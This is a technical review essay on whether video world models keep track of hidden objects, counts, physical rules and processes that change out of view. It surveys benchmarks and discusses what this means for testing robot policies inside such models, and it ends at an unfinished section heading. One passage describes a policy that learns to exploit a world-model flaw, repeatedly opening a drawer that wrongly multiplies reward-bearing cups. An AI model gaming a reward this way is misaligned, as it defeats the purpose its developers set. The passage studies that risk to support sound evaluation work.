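# Whether video world models keep track of objects, counts, rules and lasting state, and what this means for testing agents in them

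## What video world models are and what would show that they hold state

A video world model is a generative model that predicts the next frames of a video from earlier frames and, usually, an agent's actions or a camera path. An interactive world model generates video piece by piece and accepts a new action from a person or program between pieces, whereas an ordinary video generator turns a prompt into a finished clip. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, since succeeded by Genie 4 (October 2026), turns a text prompt into a world that users can explore in real time for several minutes. Oasis renders a Minecraft-like game from keyboard and mouse input.

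Video world models appeal to people who build robots and other agents largely because generated trials cost less than real ones. Each trial of a real robot needs hardware and a person who resets the scene, watches the run and records the score, as Mei, Yin and colleagues point out in *Robotic Video World Models* (2026). A generated trial needs only computation, but it is informative only if the model gets the facts that decide the outcome right. Suppose a robot at a table with three cups puts two of them in a drawer and shuts it. If its next task is to lay the table for three, the outcome depends on whether the video shows both cups when the drawer opens again. A video that showed only one would look just as realistic.

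### How the model generates a world

Modeling raw video pixel by pixel takes a lot of computation, so many systems compress it first. An encoder network turns each frame, or a few frames together, into a much smaller array of numbers, called latents, and a decoder turns latents back into pixels. In Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent from Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), the predicting network receives each frame of 640 by 360 pixels as 256 tokens, which here are short vectors of continuous numbers. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey by Wu, Luo and colleagues, notes that this compression determines whether small objects and fast motion are preserved at all.

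The second step generates the latents of the next frame, and there are two main ways to do it. Dreamer 4 uses a form of diffusion. During training, the system mixes clean latents $z_1$ with random noise $z_0$,

$$\tilde z = (1-\tau)\,z_0 + \tau\,z_1,$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean), and the network learns to restore $z_1$. To generate a frame it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in several passes, four in Dreamer 4. The alternative is token prediction. Here the encoder replaces each latent with the number of an entry in a fixed list, the codebook, and a transformer predicts these numbers one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Both methods draw a sample, so the same past can lead to different futures.

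Video world models also take actions as input. Dreamer 4 interleaves mouse and keyboard tokens with frame tokens. Other models append the action to the latents as extra channels, use attention from the video features to the action, or use the action to rescale the network's activations.

A policy, the trained program that chooses an agent's actions, receives the model's latest output and picks an action. The model then generates the next frame, which joins the past frames used for the next prediction. A run of these repeated steps is called a rollout. From the second step on, the model is continuing its own output, so a small mistake in one frame becomes part of the input for the next. To counter this, Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to past frames, which makes the network less sensitive to small imperfections in them. This helps with blur and drift but does not restore an object that has disappeared,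 such as a cup.

Developers use the loop for both training and testing, and the model's errors have different effects in each. In training, the policy acts inside the model and is updated using a predicted reward. The updated policy then visits situations that may be missing from the model's data, and errors compound along the paths the policy chooses. If cups multiplied whenever the drawer opened, a policy rewarded for each cup could learn to keep opening and shutting the drawer. For this reason, World-VLA-Loop, a system in the survey by Wu and colleagues, feeds the updated policy's rollouts back into the world model. In testing, the policy is fixed. The tester runs it many times, a person or a judge model (a vision-language model that processes the video) scores each run, and the scores are used to estimate how the policy would perform in reality. A later real trial can still reveal a bad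 habit learned in training. An error in the simulated test directly affects the estimate, and real trials may not catch it because the test is meant to avoid the need for them.

### State, observation and the shut drawer

The state of a world is the set of facts at one moment that, with later actions, determine what can happen next. After the robot shuts the drawer, the state includes one cup on the table, two in the drawer, drawer shut. These facts take separate values (there is no drawer with 1.7 cups in it), which makes them discrete state. An observation is what the camera delivers. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, the state $w_t$ changes under an action $a_t$, and the frame $x_t$ depends on the state and on the camera's position $\pi_t$:

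$$w_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid w_t, a_t), \qquad x_t \sim \mathcal{O}(\cdot \mid w_t, \pi_t).$$

A world is partially observable when different states can give the same observation. With the shut drawer, the last frame shows one cup and a drawer front, and it would look the same whether there were no cups inside or five. But the action "open the drawer" would lead to a different picture in each case. The number of hidden cups is also persistent state, which means it lasts even while nothing on screen shows it.

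A model needs more than the last frame, and it usually gets it from a context window, a fixed stretch of recent frames. In *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call such models "stateless" because they use the window of past frames in place of a state ($S_t \approx O_{t-k:t}$). Dreamer 4's window covers 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play, compared with 0.8 to 1.6 seconds for earlier Minecraft models.

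Suppose the robot shuts the drawer and then wipes the table for fifteen seconds, so that every frame in a 9.6-second window shows one cup and a shut drawer. In a second run, the drawer was empty from the start and there was only ever one cup. If the two windows are identical, the model's predictions are identical too, whatever its size or training. If it draws two cups in the drawer with probability $p$ and an empty drawer otherwise, it is right with probability $p$ in the first run and $1-p$ in the second, which averages one half for any $p$. More data can teach it how many cups drawers usually contain, but not how many are in this one. It can do better only if something visible in the window still depends on the count.

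Windows stay short because attention, the operation by which a transformer relates every token to every other, requires computation that grows with the square of the length. The limit also affects training. *Memorizon* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that the shortest genuine return to a place in its video collection took 13.25 seconds, and that only 3.8% of 30-second stretches contained a return. Training on ten-second clips therefore never penalizes a model for redrawing a revisited place wrongly. Rollouts last minutes, however, and *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (2026) reports that visual persistence falls off quickly once generation runs past the training length. *GROME* (2026) describes the same loss for changing states as well as for the layout of a scene.

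One remedy, used by Liao and colleagues, is to store old frames and, for each new piece of video, fetch those whose camera view best overlaps the upcoming one. When the researchers swapped in frames from another video, agreement between two visits to a place fell by 83%, which shows that the model uses the fetched frames. This method is close to what is needed for a room that never changes, but tracking the cups in the drawer is harder. All fetched frames share one position index in this design, so the model has no direct information about how old each one is. If one frame shows three cups on the table and another shows one, the frames alone don't settle whether two cups went into the drawer or came out of it. Other models carry forward a compact internal summary and update it at every step, $S_t = \mathrm{Enc}(S_{t-1}, O_t, A_{t-1})$. The summary can hold the count, but nothing forces the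 network to store it there. A third option is to keep the record outside the video model, in text, a table or a program.

### Why discrete tokens are not discrete state

Codebook models work with discrete units, which makes it tempting to think that they handle discrete facts. The units are of the wrong kind. In one tokenizer that Kim, Sun and colleagues use in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026), the program cuts each frame into a grid of patches and replaces each patch $p_i$ with the number of the most similar patch in the codebook:

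$$q_i = \arg\min_{k}\,\lVert p_i - c_k\rVert^2.$$

Token 417 thus means roughly "this square looks like stored patch 417". Other tokenizers look up learned features instead of raw patches, but each number still describes a region of the picture. A cup that covers six squares becomes six numbers, none of which stands for the whole cup. No number stands for "three cups" either, and the cups behind the drawer front cover no squares, so they get no numbers.

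Kim and colleagues report that over long rollouts, token-based models duplicate objects, lose them, or turn them into other objects. They attribute this to models predicting which token belongs in each position without tracking where it came from. Their fix fills each position of the next frame either with a token copied from the previous frame or with a new one. With this fix, an agent reached a return of 72.5% in Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game, compared with a previous best of 67.4%. Copying helps visible objects persist, but it doesn't help with the hidden cups, because the previous frame contains no tokens for them.

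Conversely, a network with continuous latents can represent a discrete fact, for instance by keeping "drawer open" and "drawer shut" in well-separated regions of its activations. We need experiments to find out whether a model holds a count, because knowing if its latents are continuous or discrete isn't enough.

### Four kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence can help show whether a video world model holds state. From the weakest to the strongest reason to trust a test of an agent inside the model, they are how the video looks, what can be read from the network's activations, what happens when those activations are edited, and how well the model matches the real environment.

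The video itself is the easiest evidence to obtain. Wu and colleagues distinguish two properties it can have. A video is temporally coherent if neighboring frames fit together, and world-consistent if at least one lawful sequence of states could have produced all of its frames. If two cups go into a drawer and it later opens to show only one, each frame can follow smoothly from the one before, but no lawful sequence of states explains the missing cup. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) observes that a longer video demonstrates a longer rollout, not a consistent state. A look-away test, which hides an object or process for a while and checks it on return, gives better evidence. In the cup example, the tester has to vary the number of hidden cups from zero to three and check that the video matches, because a model that always draws two cups will pass if every trial hides two.

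If it does follow, the model carried the count in those trials by some means. It is less clear whether it will do so elsewhere. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe position from a lookup table. The program is perfectly accurate but contains nothing one would want to call a model of the game. A wrong video is also ambiguous, because the network may hold the count but fail to draw it, though this makes no difference to a policy that sees only the frames.

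A probe is a small model trained to read a fact about the world from a network's activations. To test for a count, one would run the world model on many videos with different numbers of hidden cups, record its activations after the drawer shuts, and train a linear classifier to output the count. If the classifier succeeds on new videos, the activations contain the count. Li and colleagues add conditions that keep this finding from being trivial. The probe must be simple, because a complex one may compute the count itself. An equally simple function must also be unable to read the count straight from the input frames, because otherwise the network has contributed nothing. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews another safeguard, control tasks that a probe can solve only by memorizing. If a probe does well on those, its success on the real question is weak evidence.

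A probe cannot show that a model uses the information the probe finds. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that activations may contain leftovers from earlier processing that later computations don't use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found an example in an image classifier they had trained to count black shapes. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the summary token on which the network bases its answer. But replacing that token with the one from an image with a different count did not change the answer until the final layers. In the middle layers, the probe read the count poorly from the tokens on the shapes themselves, yet transplanting those tokens changed the answer. Although this classifier worked on still images, a probe for hidden cups in a video model could also find information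 the model doesn't use or miss information it does use.

The transplant is a simple state edit, a change to a network's activations meant to change one fact in the world it generates. For the drawer, we could take activations from a run with one hidden cup, insert them into a run with two, and let the model continue. If the drawer opens to show one cup, and the robot and the table stay as they were, those activations helped to determine what the video showed. Researchers have tried reading and editing activations in this way in networks for Othello, Atari games and moving discs. This is much better evidence than a probe alone, but the edit has to produce the intended value. In one of Huang and Chang's examples, the true count was three, but transplants into an image with one shape raised the answer only to two.

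Edits to activations can also mislead in a subtler way. Makelov and Lange (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that editing a selected part of the activations can change the output as if a fact had changed, but through a dormant pathway that plays no part in the network's normal operation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds such effects in unmodified networks on natural tasks, using edits obtained by training. Replacing the whole state at the same point leaves the dormant part inactive, which makes it a useful comparison. Other researchers have replied that these effects can still be meaningful, and the dispute is open. Even an edit that avoids this problem is evidence only about the situations in which researchers tested it.

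Agreement with the real environment is the most direct measure of what a tester wants to know. To check it, one can train a policy inside the model and then run it in reality, or run a finished policy in both and compare the results. These tests require no theory of how the network works, and for the same reason they explain little. A policy that never reopens the drawer will do equally well in a model that has lost the cups. Matching success rates can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose that in 100 runs the model turns 10 real successes into failures by losing a cup, and 10 real failures into successes by supplying one. The model's success rate would match the real one even though 20 results were wrong. Comparing individual runs from the same starting scenes would expose these errors.

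The agreement also covers only the policies and situations in the comparison. Wu and colleagues caution that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model. This is a particular problem for safety tests, which tend to involve a new policy in a rare and dangerous situation, where real runs to compare against are scarcest.

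## Bouncing balls and changed conditions: does the model learn a rule or copy a similar example?

A world model that had learned how things move could still predict what happens next in the rare situations that safety tests tend to involve. A model that copied the most similar clip from its training would do just as well on familiar scenes but go wrong on new ones, and the video might look equally good in both cases. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish the two in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained their own models on simulated clips, so they knew both the true motion and every example the models had seen. Their models are small by today's standards, but other researchers still use the data.

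### Inside and outside the training range

Kang and colleagues trained diffusion models of 22.5 million to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million clips of a flat world ten units wide. In each clip, a ball moves at constant speed, two balls collide and bounce apart, or a ball flies in an arc. A clip lasts 32 frames, or 3.2 seconds. The model gets the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generates the rest. In the training clips, speeds ranged from 1 to 4 units per second and radii from 0.7 to 1.5 units. Some test clips stayed within these ranges. In others, the balls had speeds below 0.8 or above 4.5, radii outside the training range, or both.

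To score a video, a program found each ball from its colored pixels, calculated its velocity in every frame and compared this with the simulator:

$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|v^i_t-\hat v^i_t\right|,$$

where $N$ is the number of balls and $T$ the set of frames that show them whole. Even the simulator's own clips score about 0.010, because the pixel method is slightly imprecise.

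For a single ball at constant speed, the smallest model, trained on the least data, had an error of 0.022 inside the training range. The 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million clips reduced this to 0.012, close to the minimum. Outside the range, the same model's error was 0.427, more than 35 times as high. A steady error of that size would leave the ball about 1.2 units out of place by the end of the clip.

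More data did not fix this. As the training set of a mid-sized model grew from 30,000 to 300,000 to 3 million clips, its error outside the range went from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358. A larger model, with 456 million parameters, did no better. Compression wasn't the cause, since encoding and decoding a genuine clip raised the error only from 0.0099 to 0.0105. In the collision scenes, supplying the starting state as numbers made the errors outside the range slightly worse, and supplying it as text made them much worse.

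### What the model falls back on

Further experiments suggest that the models were copying similar training examples instead of applying a rule. In one, the training clips contained only slow balls (1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0). Given a ball of medium speed, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down toward one of the two groups. When the researchers narrowed the gap, or restored some of the missing speeds while keeping the total at 200,000 clips, the model handled most speeds in between. In collisions, the model also did well on pairs of speeds surrounded by training examples and badly on pairs beyond their outer edge.

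In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained one model only on clips of fast balls and another on the same clips plus their mirror images. They then gave both models three frames of a slow ball moving right. The model trained without mirrored clips kept the ball moving right, usually too fast. The model trained with them sometimes sent the ball back to the left. The researchers conclude that the models generalize "case by case", by imitating the closest training example.

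To find out which training examples a model treats as closest to a new case, the researchers trained one on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a red square or a blue ball. In all 1,400 tests, the model kept the color and changed the shape. A red square, for example, turned into a ball right after the given frames. From similar tests of other pairs of features, the researchers derived an order of priority: color, then size, then velocity, then shape.

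Some preferences in this order are stronger than others. The model clearly favored color over velocity. When the training clips paired blue with high speed, slow blue balls sped up and stayed blue. But the model could usually combine color and size correctly when sizes varied continuously, and the project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, describes the preference for size over velocity as slight.

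Kang and colleagues think the order reflects how many pixels each feature affects. Changing a ball's color alters nearly every pixel on it, while turning a square into a ball alters only the corners. They tested this with a red ring and a blue ball. Turning a ring into a ball means filling its center and clearing its outside, which changes many more pixels. The model no longer always preserved color over shape, and it sometimes turned the red ring into a blue ring.

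If they are right, how well a model preserves a fact depends on how much of the picture it occupies, regardless of its consequences, which is a problem for anyone who needs the state to be correct. An object's shape affects whether it rolls, fits through an opening or can be gripped, while its color usually doesn't. A door latch may cover a few dozen pixels, and the cups in a shut drawer cover none. But the exact order may not hold for larger models trained on ordinary video, because these scenes contained little besides one or two colored shapes.

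### New combinations of familiar things

Most new situations combine familiar things in an unfamiliar way, and more data did help with these. Kang and colleagues used a puzzle simulator with eight kinds of object, including balls, bars and jars. Each scene contained a red ball and four of the eight kinds, which gives 70 possible combinations. They held back ten combinations for testing and trained their largest model on 6, 30 or 60 of the others. Ten people judged whether the objects in the generated videos moved as they should. On the unseen combinations, the share of videos judged abnormal fell from 67% with 6 training combinations to 18% with 30 and 10% with 60. For a smaller model trained on all 60, the share was 24%.

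Each combination came with 100,000 clips, so the larger sets had more data as well as more variety. The earlier experiment with the missing speeds is cleaner evidence that variety matters, because it kept the number of clips the same.

In most of the abnormal videos that Kang and colleagues examined, objects disappeared or changed shape. In a small experiment that may explain why, the training clips showed balls colliding and, separately, balls bouncing off a wall, but never a red ball bouncing. When a collision sent balls toward the wall, the red ball sometimes vanished. The researchers suggest that the model had switched to imitating the bounce clips, which contained no red ball. In an agent test, a vanished ball would be an error of discrete state.

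With better coverage in the training data, the models could chain a collision and a bounce that they had seen only separately. Newer models still do worse on such chains than on single events. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning in video, reports generally lower scores when the position or velocity resulting from one physical law is the starting point for the next.

### Changing one condition in a real scene

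The ball experiments used purpose-built models and toy scenes, whereas *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested nine existing video generators on real driving and robot-arm scenes. It used 319 pairs of prompts, each pair describing the same scene with one condition changed, such as gentle or hard braking, or a dry or icy road. Neither prompt states the outcome. A model that returned the same convincing video for both prompts would pass a test that scored each video separately.

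Gemini 3.1 Pro served as the judge model and answered yes-or-no questions about each pair:

- Adherence: do the two videos show different actions, in the way the prompts ask?
- Physics: does the motion match until the changed condition takes effect, and then diverge plausibly?
- Environment: do the backgrounds match?
- Outcome: do the final states differ in the right direction?

The paired score is the average of the four pass rates. The judge also scored each video alone on the first three points. Its judgments matched human labels 82.3% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (84.0%).

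| Model | Single-video score (%) | Paired score (%) | Outcome only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0 | 51.7 | 45.1 |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9 | 50.9 | 44.8 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5 | 41.8 | 32.0 |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 (open) | 50.8 | 32.9 | 14.7 |
| Seedance 1.5 | 52.7 | 32.4 | 26.0 |
| Wan2.2 (open) | 46.1 | 28.4 | 17.2 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (open) | 51.7 | 27.0 | 10.7 |
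| CogVideoX 1.5 (open) | 34.2 | 22.7 | 11.3 |

No model scored above 52%, and the four open models averaged 27.8%. Even these scores overstate how well the models respond to the changed condition. A model that ignored it and returned the same video twice could still score 25% by passing the background check every time and failing the other three. The outcome column is more informative, and the open models average about 13% on it.

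Success depended on which condition changed. Averaged over the nine models, the outcome was right in 40.4% of pairs that changed the force or degree of an action, 14.2% of those that changed surface friction, and only 7.4% of those that changed an object's mass, the lowest rate. Cai and colleagues suggest that models do better when a change has visually prominent effects. Hard acceleration looks very different from a gentle start, and training video contains plenty of both. Friction shows up only in how far something slides, and a picture doesn't show mass at all. In one friction pair, a model drew a snowy road correctly but stopped the car in the same distance as on a dry one. The pattern fits the pixel explanation from the ball experiments, although the researchers didn't vary prominence separately from how common each situation is in training video.

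Timing was nearly as hard as friction, at 15.3%. In one robot pair, the gripper either closes around a marker or closes in mid-air before reaching it. The model showed the robot picking up the marker both times. Whether the robot holds the marker is a discrete fact that a policy test has to get right, and here the video would have made a failure look like a success.

The benchmark also measures whether models follow instructions, since the prompted action never happened in about half of the failed outcomes. Each of the 2,871 results covers one pair of videos from one model. In 314 of them, both videos passed every individual check, and the outcome was wrong in only 8.3% of those 314. These were probably the easier cases, but the figure suggests that much of the low paired score comes from videos that were already faulty on their own. All nine models ran on text prompts, so the scores apply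 only loosely to world models that respond to an agent's actions.

### One physical concept at a time

*WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests one concept at a time, because when a complicated scene goes wrong, it is hard to tell which law the model broke. One part covers motion, support, perspective and the persistence of hidden objects (a simple kind of look-away test). It measures how much each object in the generated video overlaps with its true position, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Among NVIDIA's Cosmos models, a version of Cosmos-1 had the best average on simulated scenes, scoring 0.45 over 33 frames, but it scored only 0.26 over 121 frames. The newer Cosmos-2.5 scored 0.35.

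Overlap penalizes small errors heavily, because a tiny error before a collision can put everything in the wrong place afterwards. The other part of the benchmark avoids this by estimating physical constants from the generated motion. For real footage of falling objects, this method gives a gravitational acceleration of 9.78 m/s², against a true value of 9.81. For videos that models generated from simulated scenes, it gives 10.5 for Cosmos-2.5, 5.8 for Kling 3.0, 1.2 for Runway Gen-4.5 and −0.2 for CogVideoX, whose objects on average drifted slightly upward.

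The result for Cosmos-2.5 is weaker than it looks, because its standard deviation was 3.9 and its average fell to 4.8 on real scenes. A version of Cosmos-2 showed the opposite pattern, averaging 4.3 on simulated scenes and 8.9 on real ones. Neither model produced a stable value for gravity. A single image doesn't show whether a clip is in slow motion, and playing a fall at half speed cuts the apparent acceleration to a quarter. This could explain errors in models that start from one image, but not in the Cosmos models, which received several frames.

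Objects usually fell along the right kind of path, straight down or in an arc, even when their acceleration was wrong. Models also made unusual materials, such as very thick honey or slippery plastic, behave more like average ones than they should. Upadhyay and colleagues attribute this to reliance on common patterns in the training data. For example, models showed a ball rolling down a ramp well but did poorly on its collision with a block at the bottom.

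### Narrow data or a missing rule?

One could object that the ball experiments were too demanding. A model trained only on speeds from 1 to 4 has no evidence about a speed of 6, and many rules fit its data equally well. On this view, the models could learn the rule from broad enough data.

The hundredfold increase in data doesn't settle the matter, because all the new clips came from the same range of speeds and sizes. When Kang and colleagues broadened the data by filling gaps or adding combinations, errors fell sharply, so the objection explains much of the failure. But the rule for a single ball is very simple (it keeps its current speed), and the model did not learn it from 3 million examples. A model that can handle a situation only after seeing examples all around it is still interpolating.

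Kang and colleagues also took Stable Video Diffusion, which had already learned from internet video, and trained it further on the ball clips. Its error was 0.051 inside the range and 0.908 outside, both higher than for their own mid-sized model. This is weak evidence against the objection, because the further training used the same narrow clips and the model did not fully learn even those.

However, these models can generalize slightly beyond their training examples, so "copying" is too strong a word for what they do. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) compared diffusion models with a baseline that always outputs the nearest training value. The models beat this baseline at all but one of the unfamiliar object sizes tested, but they were accurate only up to about 4 pixels above the training range and 2 below it. For positions, accuracy was 97% between training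 values, 49% at 4.6 pixels outside the range and 11% at 5.8 pixels.

Whether the model learns a rule or copies a similar example, people testing robots face much the same problem, because a simulated test is reliable only where the training video covers the conditions well. Real scenes vary in so many ways at once that a scenario can be ordinary in every respect and still be a combination missing from the training video.

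Models may also represent more physics than their videos show. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran real and simulated clips backward through three video generators and trained linear probes to tell physically possible events from impossible ones. The probes reached 81% accuracy on the activations of one model, Wan, but only 50%, chance level, on the compressed video it received as input. The network had therefore computed something relevant to physics, even though such models generate videos that break the same laws. But recognizing an impossible event is easier than predicting the right one, and the model may not use the information the probes found. The researchers also added noise to parts of the network, but they used the same probes to measure how plausible the resulting videos were. A state edit that changed a ball's speed would be a better test.

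## Looking away and back: does hidden state keep changing?

While the robot's drawer is shut, the cups inside don't change, so a model that redraws them as they were gets them right. But many hidden things do change. If a robot lights a burner under a pan and goes to fetch a plate, the pan should be hot when it comes back into view. A video world model therefore has to keep the pan in existence, which requires what psychologists call object permanence, and also heat it while it is out of view. If the model only preserves the pan, whatever is out of view stays unchanged, and a robot that forgets the burner does no harm in the simulation.

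Freezing is a serious error for safety tests because dangers that grow out of sight, such as an overheating pan or an overflowing sink, never develop. This leads to missed hazards, where the simulated test shows no problem with a policy that would act unsafely in reality. Freezing can also cause false alarms, since a hot pan never cools while out of view.

### Hiding a process halfway through

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) introduces StEvo-Bench, a set of 225 tasks that test whether video models keep track of a changing process while it is out of view. Each task starts from an image and a prompt that sets a process going, such as a hand tipping over the first domino or a pitcher pouring water into a glass. Partway through, the process goes out of view. For general video generators, the prompt specifies that a curtain or a piece of cardboard blocks the camera,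 or that the lights go out. For models that follow a camera path, the camera turns away and then back.

A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then answers five yes-or-no questions about the video. Two of them check that the test took place: did the process start as the prompt asked, and did the object disappear completely while the process was under way? The other three concern the result:

- Progress: did the process move on at all while hidden, whatever its physical errors?
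- Physics: is the video free of impossible events, such as water flowing upward?
- Coherence: is the scene otherwise the same, with nothing vanishing, jumping or changing its appearance without a cause?

A video succeeds only if it passes all five. The last four models in the table follow a camera path.

| Model | Object hidden (%) | Progress (%) | Physics (%) | Coherence (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
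| Veo 3 | 81.6 | 17.4 | 82.6 | 66.5 | 8.7 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 69.4 | 13.1 | 85.5 | 69.7 | 8.1 |
| Wan 2.2 | 46.2 | 7.7 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 0.9 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.2 | 4.1 | 42.1 | 59.1 | 0.9 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 22.2 | 1.4 | 68.5 | 67.1 | 0.5 |
| Genie 3 | 84.7 | 2.9 | 15.2 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 55.4 | 0.0 | 72.2 | 88.2 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-World | 35.6 | 3.4 | 40.7 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| GEN3C | 90.6 | 0.0 | 30.6 | 82.4 | 0.0 |

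The models struggled most with keeping a process going while it was out of sight. In one Veo 3 video, an air mattress with an open valve stops deflating once the lights go out. Sometimes a process even runs backward. A blog post about the benchmark, *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, shows a cup that is being filled when LingBot-World's camera turns away and is empty when the camera turns back.

HY-WorldPlay had the best coherence score but showed no progress. A frozen scene scores well on coherence because nothing in it vanishes or jumps, so a benchmark that measured only consistency would have ranked HY-WorldPlay first. Genie 3 hid the object in most of its videos but usually failed on physics and coherence as well as progress.

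When the camera-controlled models did continue a process, they tended not to follow the camera path. In one example, the camera is supposed to keep turning right during a rocket launch, but it tilts up slightly to follow the rocket. Ma and colleagues saw this in Genie 3 and LingBot-World, the only camera-controlled models that made any progress.

### The same processes in full view

These results would be weak evidence about hidden state if the models couldn't render the processes at all, so Ma and colleagues also ran Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro without hiding anything. Averaged over the two models, the process progressed in 84.6% of the full-view videos, compared with 17.4% when something hid it. The success rate fell from 46.2% in full view to 12.4% when the process was hidden.

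That 12.4% is higher than either model's success rate in the table above, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the two figures cover different videos. Ma and colleagues say they score only videos in which the process started and the object was out of sight. But CogVideoX hid the object in only 22.2% of its videos, or about 50 if it made one per task. One success in 50 would be 2%, and the table gives 0.5%. So the table seems to count every video, including those that don't meet the conditions, while the full-view comparison may count only those that do. If so, 12.4% is the better estimate of how often Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro update a hidden process correctly. Either figure is far below 46.2%.

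The models can therefore continue most of these processes as long as they are drawing them. When the water is in view, every frame shows its level, and the next frame needs only slightly more water. When the cardboard hides the water, the model has to work out how much ran in during the gap and draw the new level without having drawn the levels in between.

A model with a short context window cannot recover some hidden facts, but this is probably not why Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro fail. General video generators typically produce all the frames of a short clip together, so the frames before the cardboard appears remain available. Ma and colleagues suspect that attention works poorly over a long stretch of frames with no information about the process. A short window did matter for AETHER, a camera-controlled model that they examined only through examples. Its context is 41 frames, and it lost the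 object altogether.

### Why the return needs its own score

A low score on a look-away test can have several causes. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat that is supposed to jump from the floor onto a bed while the camera is turned away. When the camera returns, the cat may still be on the floor, or it may have vanished or split in two. The camera may also never have turned, in which case the video doesn't test hidden state, however good it looks.

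Their benchmark, WRBench, therefore gives separate scores for the camera movement, the image quality, the event while it is visible, and the object's return to view. One judge model first checks whether the object left the view and came back clearly enough to assess. If it did, a second judge model scores the object's position and state. The 23 video models produced 9,600 videos, and only 2,073 (22%) contained a return that the second judge could score.

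| Model | Videos with a checkable return (%) | State while visible | State on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN3C | 73.0 | 0.558 | 0.640 |
| InSpatio World 14B | 62.3 | 0.668 | 0.664 |
| HyDRA | 33.2 | 0.500 | 0.445 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1, 14B | 18.2 | 0.530 | 0.621 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1, 1.3B | 13.8 | 0.513 | 0.657 |
| LingBot-World (action version) | 6.4 | 0.719 | 0.725 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 6.3 | 0.759 | 0.642 |

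Hailuo 2.3 drew visible events better than any other model, but it mostly kept the object on screen. Averaging over all its videos would have inflated its score by including those that didn't test hidden state. GEN3C, which works from a source video and a stored 3D record of the scene, brought the object back into view in 73% of its videos. It drew visible events much worse than Hailuo did, but the two models scored almost the same on the object's state when it came back.

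Across the 23 models, the scores for position and state while visible had a correlation of 0.97 with each other. Both correlated less strongly with the scores on return (0.60 to 0.79). So a model that draws visible events well is somewhat more likely to get the return right, but there are too many exceptions for image quality to replace a look-away test. Models that drew positions well also tended to produce fewer checkable returns (a correlation of −0.42).

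These scores are not success rates. For each question $q$, the judge gives a probability $p_q$ that the answer is yes, and the score for a video is the average probability of the desired answer:

$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n} e_q,\qquad e_q=\begin{cases}p_q & \text{if the answer should be yes}\\ 1-p_q & \text{if it should be no.}\end{cases}$$

Most models scored between 0.55 and 0.72 on the returned state. That is not far above 0.5, the score a judge would produce if it could not tell and gave every answer a probability of one half.

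Larger models did not get higher returned-state scores. In Wan-Fun 2.1, a camera-controlled version of the open video generator Wan, the 14-billion-parameter model produced a checkable return in more videos than the 1.3-billion-parameter model (18.2% versus 13.8%), but its returned-state score was lower (0.62 versus 0.66). In the newer Wan-Fun 2.2, the score fell less, from 0.664 for the 5-billion-parameter version to 0.649 for the version that uses 14 billion parameters at a time.

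I would not conclude from this that size does harm.

LingBot-World seems to have made about 500 videos, since its 6.4% amounts to 32 videos. If each version also made about 500, the first pair of scores is based on roughly 70 and 90 videos. The larger model may also have brought back harder cases. Still, a tenfold increase in size produced no visible gain.

### Moved objects and objects changed in place

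WRBench covers 25 kinds of scene, each with four versions of the event: the object moves, changes in place (by folding or tipping over, for instance), does both or does neither. Lu and colleagues can therefore estimate the effect of each kind of change. Adding a move raised the returned-state score by 0.038, while adding a change in place lowered it by 0.068. The gap was wider for some models, such as GEN3C, which scored 0.711 on the returned state after moves and 0.559 after changes in place.

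Lu and colleagues suggest that when an object moves, the model has a new location for it and can use the fixed background as a guide, but has no such guide when an object changes without moving. GEN3C's stored 3D record may make this problem worse because it holds surfaces as they were and can't include later changes.

Part of the difficulty is drawing such changes at all, since changes in place also lowered the position score by 0.114 while the object was still visible. The visible state score barely changed, though, so the drop in the state score after the object returned probably reflects some additional loss while it was hidden.

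The result of a robot test often depends on changes in place, such as a switch flipping, a lid coming off, or a burner coming on. These are also typical examples of discrete state. A simulator that handles rolling balls and walking people tolerably well may still be unreliable for these changes.

### Remembering a place and updating it

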